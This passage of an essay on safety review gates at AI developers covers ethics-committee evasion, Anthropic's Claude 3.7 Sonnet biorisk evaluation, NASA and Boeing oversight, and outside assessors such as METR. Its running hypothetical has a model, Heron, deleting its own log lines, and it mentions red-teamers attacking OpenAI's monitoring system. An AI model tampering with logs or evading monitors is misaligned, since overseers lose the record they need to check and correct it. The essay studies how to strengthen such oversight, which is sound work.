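In one of the paper's cases, which the authors adapted, a researcher lost two appeals, then submitted an article with invented data and claimed to have followed the committee's requirements. Another researcher routinely starts collecting data before approval because she finds the reviews too slow. A third collects most of her data as "regular educational assignments", much as a development team might file a retrained model as a "configuration update". Others fill their applications with boring details and leave out anything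 controversial.

*Fairness and common sense can ease tensions* (2006), a trade article based on an interview with Koocher, presents all this as the result of an anonymous survey with roughly 400 to 600 replies. That makes the evidence sound stronger than it is. The research grant, summarised on Grantome, proposed three separate studies: a large survey of what scientists value, an experiment with fictional cases, and a pilot collection of real incidents. The link between unfairness and misconduct was a prediction. The experiment would test whether scientists judge misconduct less harshly when the committee has behaved unjustly, but judging it less harshly doesn't show that they would commit it themselves.

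The incidents show that some researchers evade review, but not how many. They can't establish why, because a researcher who wanted to avoid review anyway would also have reason to blame the committee. For a safety team, the argument is a plausible warning that delay and vague objections might lead researchers to evade review.

Koocher's experience suggests that giving researchers a chance to correct the facts can settle a dispute without a formal appeal. He wanted to ask seriously ill adolescents, "Do you ever worry about dying?" A physician on the committee objected, and other members began to have doubts. The researchers pointed out that hundreds of adolescents elsewhere had answered the same question with no reported ill effects, and the committee let them go ahead.

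Koocher also thinks committees should decide on the balance of evidence, so that one forceful member can't block an acceptable study. He makes this argument mainly for research in which the worst risk is emotional distress. The balance of evidence would be a poor standard for a model that might help someone build a weapon, since a 51% chance that the model is safe would be enough for approval.

### The warning before Claude 3.7 Sonnet

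In mid-February 2025, Anthropic was days away from releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet when Amodei learned in a Slack message that senior members of its safety team feared the model could help someone create a biological weapon, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as ‘Ethical’ AI Alternative* (2025).

The full report in Bloomberg Businessweek describes what followed. Members of Anthropic's frontier red team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, were at a security conference in Santa Cruz, California. They tested the model in a hotel room with outside biosecurity experts, while Amodei joined by video. The staff offered to work through the night, finish within 72 hours and keep to the release schedule. Amodei says he replied, "If you do that, you will not do a good job," and told them to take longer. After almost a week, they concluded that the model was less capable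 than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

The staff volunteered for a hurried review. Safety specialists know when a launch is due and may try to fit their tests around it. Here the chief executive moved the date to suit the tests, whereas OpenAI's testers had to fit theirs around the GPT-4o launch. However, the account comes from Amodei himself, and the tests gave the result he would have hoped for. We can't tell what he would have done with a bad result while he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $60 billion. The people who raised the alarm were also senior, and an engineer like Ines might not have reached him.

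Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* describes the formal decision. The red team wrote a report on the model's capabilities, and a separate team called Alignment Stress Testing criticised the report. The early results were hard to interpret, so the two teams argued over several rounds. Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, then made the decision. The card covers the whole evaluation, so it isn't clear which results came from the week after the warning.

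They had to decide whether the model needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. Anthropic requires these for a model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make or obtain a weapon of mass destruction and use it. In the main trial, people had 12 hours over two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others could also use a version of Claude without its safeguards.

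| Measure | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of plans made with Claude | 80% indicates ASL-3; below 50% suggests several key steps are wrong | 50% for outside participants, 57% for Anthropic staff |
| Improvement over people without Claude | Up to 2.8 times is acceptable; 5 times or more adds significant risk | About 2.1 times |
| Long virology tasks done by the model | Above 80% indicates ASL-3; below 50% rules it out | 69.7% |
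| Questions on which the model matched or beat experts | More than 80%, or 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |

The thresholds didn't settle the question because, although two of these results were on the safe side, the plan scores and the virology tasks fell in or at the edge of the undecided range. One participant's plan scored 91%. Anthropic decided that ASL-2, the less demanding level, was still appropriate, partly because nobody had produced a convincing plan without critical mistakes. It also warned that its next model had a substantial chance of needing ASL-3. A month later, Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) described "early warning" signs of rapid progress in dangerous capabilities, but again placed current models below its thresholds for substantially higher risk.

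An outsider who disagrees with this decision can see roughly where it relied on judgment, which is much of the value of written reasons. Anthropic withheld some thresholds and results it considered too sensitive to publish, but shared the full assessment with its outside testing partners. A safety team could similarly show an appeal reviewer evidence that it can't show the whole development team.

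### Fixed thresholds or judgment

A year later, Anthropic softened the central commitment of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Axios' *The race to catch Claude* (2026). Axios reports that the company acknowledged that one company's safety pledges won't last if its rivals have no such constraints. Many people had understood earlier versions of the policy as a promise to stop if the required safeguards weren't ready, whatever competitors did. The policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise that commitment, but this was easy to miss.

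Supporters of the change accept that fixed rules had some success. The employee who led the rewrite credits them with stronger protection against people who try to trick Claude into helping with weapons. That protection required work from many departments with different priorities, and a clear shared requirement helped them cooperate.

The next level was much harder to meet. Staff generally understood it to require protection against state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought models could well reach the capabilities that triggered it within two years. The same employee saw no plausible way to be ready in time without a pause that might last years. He argued that such a pause would be a mistake if rivals carried on, and that the distant target had not created the same urgency as ASL-3. He also worried that people made to implement an unreasonable rule will follow its wording but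 ignore its purpose.

Evidence about risk can also stay unclear for a long time. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A rule that stops work whenever safety is unproven could therefore stop it for a very long time, but work might never stop if the rule requires proof of danger first.

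Critics reply that flexibility gives the company more control over how it defines the risk and how it responds. Public risk reports and outside reviews produce useful information, but they don't force anyone to delay a model. One critic doubted that Anthropic would hold back a model even if outside evaluators told it to. Supporters answer that these practices could prepare the way for binding laws. That may be right, but the practices offer little protection until such laws exist.

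The critics have the stronger point about trust inside the company. If managers loosen a rule just before it would delay a launch, staff can't tell whether the managers have learned something or just want to keep to the schedule, and the managers may not be entirely sure themselves.

A company can reduce this suspicion while admitting that its rules may change. It could set fixed thresholds for clear cases and use judgment for those in between, as Anthropic did with the virology tasks. It could also refuse to loosen a threshold for a model already under review. If the reviewers decide that 1,000 clean runs are more than they need, the lower number would first apply to the model after Heron. They should be able to tighten a rule immediately if they discover a new danger, but they should then give Ines's team written reasons and a chance to appeal.

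### Work during an appeal

Until an appeal ends, somebody has to decide whether the disputed work can continue. Let p be the chance that continuing causes harm before the appeal is over, H the cost of that harm and D the cost of stopping for the same period. Continuing has the lower expected cost only if:

p × H < D, or p < D/H

Suppose a five-day stop costs Heron's developer $10 million. If the possible harm is $1 billion, the company should continue only if the chance of harm is below 1%. If the possible harm is $200 billion, which is within OpenAI's definition of severe harm, the chance has to be below one in 20,000. It would be hard to be that confident about a model that a qualified reviewer has just refused with written reasons. Deaths are also hard to convert into dollars, which is another reason to stop.

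The default also affects how people behave. If Heron could stay on sale during an appeal, Ines's managers would have a reason to appeal every refusal and prolong each appeal as much as possible. If the launch has to wait, they will want a quick answer. The reviewers might then benefit from delay, so the appeal needs its own deadline. If the expert misses it, the case should go to another expert while the launch stays on hold.

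For minor risks, the same formula often favours letting work continue. A dispute over the wording of a help page shouldn't stop a launch, because the company can correct the page after the launch, whereas it can't take back dangerous instructions that someone has already copied.

A stop can also cover only part of a team's work. Ines's team could keep testing Heron in a sealed sandbox if the reviewers agree this is safe. The team could also spend the five days moving the log somewhere Heron can't edit it, which the team will have to do anyway if it loses the appeal.

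## Keeping reviewers independent

A reviewer who works close to a development team learns more and can win its trust more easily, but may come to share the team's goals, which scholars of regulation call capture. A more distant reviewer finds it easier to refuse, but knows less and may refuse for the wrong reasons.

Suppose a reviewer has spent six months embedded with Ines's team when Heron's log deletions appear. He knows the clean-up program has caused false alarms before. He also knows two people have postponed their holidays for the launch, which shouldn't affect his judgment but is hard to forget.

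### Who controls the reviewer's career

If reviewers report to the manager responsible for a launch, they have to oppose their own boss every time they refuse approval. If their bonuses depend on launching on time, delays also cost them money. A company can fix both problems by having the central safety team manage reviewers and set their pay. Promotion is harder to separate from the development team, because reviewers who hope to join that team one day will want its senior engineers to think well of them.

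Control of the launch date affects reviewers' independence less directly. A date fixed before testing starts puts pressure on the people running the tests, as happened with GPT-4o. If the date is set only after testing ends, they can discuss a worrying result without having to delay a planned launch.

One compromise is to have the reviewer who sits with the team gather the evidence and a colleague who doesn't know the team recommend a decision. The colleague still depends on what the first reviewer chooses to pass on, and the company needs two skilled people instead of one.

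### NASA after the Columbia accident

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. Foam from the fuel tank had damaged its left wing during launch 16 days earlier. Engineers suspected damage and asked three times for pictures of the wing in orbit, but never got them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, found that managers had in effect expected the engineers to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when they should have required proof that it was safe.

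The board blamed the organisation as well as individuals. The shuttle programme controlled its own schedule, budget and exceptions to technical rules, and safety staff depended on it for funding. Managers had a screensaver that counted down to a space station deadline. The board recommended a separate technical authority with "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost".

NASA gave authority over technical requirements, and over exceptions to them, to engineers and safety specialists outside the programme manager's chain of command. Their funding also comes from outside the programme. A new engineering and safety centre runs its own tests and takes requests from anyone at the agency.

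NASA also wrote a procedure for dissent. Someone who disagrees with a decision can accept it, disagree but support it, or file a formal dissent. For a formal dissent, the two sides write down the facts they agree on, then their positions and reasons, and take the document to the next level of management. The dispute can go all the way to NASA's administrator. A manager may carry on at risk in the meantime, but has to inform the next level up. In the Heron case, Ines and her manager could quickly agree that three of 200 runs had missing log lines and that nobody yet knew why, which would leave them arguing only about what to do.

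The new structure was tested in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might break off again. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not take the dispute further, because the crew could have sheltered on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew safely, though one safe flight doesn't show that Griffin was right. Everyone knew who had objected and who had accepted the risk, and the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, became NASA's associate administrator the following year.

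Later reviews were less favourable. In 2005, seven members of the task group that checked NASA's preparations to fly again wrote that the agency had not learned some of the lessons it should have. In its report for 2014, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel was still asking NASA to manage risk through formal processes with clear accountability. NASA's managers seem to have changed their habits more slowly than the agency changed its formal structure.

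### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lets manufacturers do much of the certification of their own aircraft. Authorized representatives on Boeing's payroll approved designs and documents on the FAA's behalf. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a US House committee investigated how the aircraft was certified.

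Its 2020 report cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the representatives who replied, 39% perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The 29% may matter more for a review gate, because if people are afraid to report pressure, the regulator receives few reports and has no reason to suspect a problem.

The committee also described a 2012 test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when flight-control software activated unexpectedly, a result he considered catastrophic. A later version of the software contributed to both crashes. Some authorized representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone at Boeing had told the FAA. Boeing's managers also had a countdown clock in a conference room.

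These representatives had more formal power than most central safety teams, since their approval counted as the regulator's, but this power didn't protect them from their employer. In 2024 an expert panel convened by the FAA found that Boeing had reorganised the unit and reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation. However, managers could still retaliate through salaries and through the rankings that determine who is furloughed first.

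Aircraft makers have decades of accident data and detailed standards, so an outsider can often tell when an engineer has departed from normal practice. Reviewers at AI developers have much less to compare a model with. They therefore rely more on the development team's knowledge, and pressure on their judgment is harder to detect afterwards.

### OpenAI's safety teams in 2026

OpenAI has reportedly moved its safety work closer to the people who build its models. Chen reported in July 2026 that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over from the departing head of safety, Johannes Heidecke (*OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*). The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) describes the change as folding safety back into research.

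An executive who runs both research and safety can settle disputes quickly, and safety staff may hear about a training run before it starts. But that executive could now settle disagreements that once went to the chief executive, without anyone more senior hearing of them. According to Hindustan Times, Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside investigators away from OpenAI's intellectual property during the Hugging Face inquiry, while a safety researcher worried that they would see too little. Both concerns were legitimate, and Glaese was responsible for both.

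In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) records that the company gave the same statement to another outlet. The Next Web admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

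The two accounts agree that different senior people now handle different risks, but disagree about whether those people still form a team. If each specialist works in a development team but reports to Jain, both descriptions could be reasonable. The specialists' independence depends more on who sets their pay and whether Jain can escalate a disagreement above research management. OpenAI's statement doesn't cover either point.

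The Next Web also gives the case for spreading the work out. People can file warnings with a central team and then forget them, whereas a biologist working alongside the engineers can spot a problem while the engineers can still fix it. OpenAI slowed down Astra after the reported change, so something in the company could still delay a model. But if nobody outside a product team sees all the evidence, a model could carry moderate risks in several areas without anyone adding them up.

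Frequent reorganisation is itself a problem, because a reviewer who expects a new boss in six months has less reason to start a long argument, and engineers may not know whom to tell about a strange result. OpenAI, for example, dissolved its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams.

### Assessors from outside the company

Outside assessors don't depend on the developer for promotion, but they do depend on it for access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators should hold no equity in a company they assess. METR's *Featured Research* notes that METR takes no payment for its evaluations but receives access and computing credits from AI companies. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it is not short of money, but a company can still refuse to invite it back. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that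 the need for good working relationships affected how METR designed the exercise, including a "silent exit" option for participating companies.

Assessors' right to publish has grown, though unevenly. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR had no right to disclose findings from its early work on GPT-4 and Claude outside the laboratories, and that this work should not be called an audit. As recently as June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the report on the Hugging Face incident and removed non-public information, although the researchers said their main conclusions survived.

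On 15 October Anthropic announced a much more open arrangement. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted strict editorial control just days earlier. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not seek approval rights over the full text of reports.

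OpenAI's four agreements followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods, but the terms differ between assessors. The table draws on the companies' and assessors' announcements, Reuters, Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and thezvi. "Not stated" means these sources do not address the point.

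| Assessor | Access | Conversations with staff | Publication | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, much as a risk assessment employee would have; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | METR publishes without approval | Narrow categories; METR may dispute a redaction publicly |
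| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Agreed models, periods and questions, for four months | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions | OpenAI may withhold supporting evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Samples and monitoring records from the largest reinforcement learning run | Not stated | Not stated for this assessment | Not stated for this assessment |
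| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, alignment tests and safety case documents, for six weeks | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Nothing about models used only inside the company | Not stated |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Not stated | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Not stated |

METR's access at Anthropic is the broadest, but it isn't the company's standard arrangement. Anthropic is developing three levels of access, and Reuters reports that an assessor at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, needs permission to publish. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compares its approach to that of regulators who station inspectors inside large banks. The comparison is generous to Anthropic, since a bank can't choose its inspectors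 or ask them to leave.

OpenAI's agreements are narrower than they first appear. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which is what a central safety team would most need an outsider to check. He also compares Goodfire's role to contract work. Transluce comes closer to examining the safety review itself. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its study of how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception.

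Even limited access can be useful, since a determined outsider may test a system harder than the people who maintain it. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a security hole that a criminal could use, but less sense for a finding that managers ignored a warning, because the company could spend the time preparing its response.

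### Whether staff can speak freely

An outside assessor could give staff somewhere to take a concern when they no longer trust their managers. It could also make staff more careful about what they say, because a casual remark might end up in a public report.

If Ines worked at Anthropic, she could describe Heron's missing log lines to METR much as she would to a colleague. METR has proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, but the accounts of Anthropic's arrangement don't say whether Ines could speak without her manager finding out.

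If she were not on OpenAI's approved list and approached Apollo, its assessors would have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. Assessors can ask for people who are not on the list, but they may not know that the most useful witness exists.

Suppose 300 people work on Heron, four of them know about the log deletions, and the company approves 15 for interviews. If it chose the 15 at random, the chance of including any of the four would be only about 19%. The company could make that chance much higher by choosing people who know the system well, or lower it if it wanted to hide the problem.

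An approved list has the advantage of making clear which staff may talk to auditors. One of the safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October has called for clear rules on such contact, and an engineer who knows she has permission may speak more freely than one who has to guess. But the other 285 people on Heron may take the list as a hint to keep quiet.

Nobody has published evidence on how staff are responding. By the end of November, METR had been inside Anthropic for about six weeks, and OpenAI had announced its agreements only two weeks earlier. It would be useful to know how many concerns staff raised without being asked, how many of those the central safety team had already heard, and whether the people who raised them later suffered for it. A count of conversations would be less useful, because people can meet an assessor often and say very little.

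### Telling trust from weakness

A safety review that never refuses or delays anything may be popular because it is weak. Suppose one submission in ten has a problem serious enough to justify a delay. Reviewers who catch these problems would have only about a 1.5% chance (0.9^40) of handling 40 submissions without delaying any. Such a record should therefore worry the company, unless the teams fixed the problems before they submitted.

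Refusals alone are too crude a measure of reviewers' independence. The Stanford ethics panel refused nothing in its first year, but it sent many proposals back with questions. A company should also count the delays and conditions its reviewers impose.

The invented figures below compare two gates that each handle 100 submissions a year. Staff like both equally.

| Measure over one year | Gate A | Gate B | How the number can mislead |
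|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who call the review fair | 85% | 85% | People may like a review because it asks nothing of them |
| Problems volunteered that no form asked about | 2 | 30 | Teams may report trivial problems to look open |
| Submissions refused, delayed or approved with conditions | 0 | 14 | Reviewers may obstruct harmless work to look strict |
| Overrides of a reviewer's recommendation | 0 | 2 | Reviewers may have stopped making unwelcome recommendations |
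| Serious problems found after approval | 9 | 2 | The count depends on how hard anyone looks |
| Deliberately planted problems caught, out of 10 | 3 | 8 | Planted problems may be easier to find than real ones |

Gate A had no overrides, but only because its reviewers never objected. Gate B's two overrides might be a concern, and the company should read the reasons for them. Still, Gate B's engineers volunteer far more and its reviewers miss far less, so the engineers' good opinion of the review probably reflects trust.

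If each of Gate B's 14 interventions stopped one serious problem, the gate caught 14 of the 16 known problems, or 88%. The true share is probably lower, because some problems are still undiscovered. A blind second review of some approved work, like the one suggested earlier for Meta, would give a better estimate.

Someone other than the head of the central safety team should collect these numbers, because the head may be reluctant to count their own mistakes. The board could do it, or an outside assessor with access to the review records. Transluce hopes to look at part of this in early 2027, when it and OpenAI intend to study how OpenAI's test results inform its decisions to release a model.
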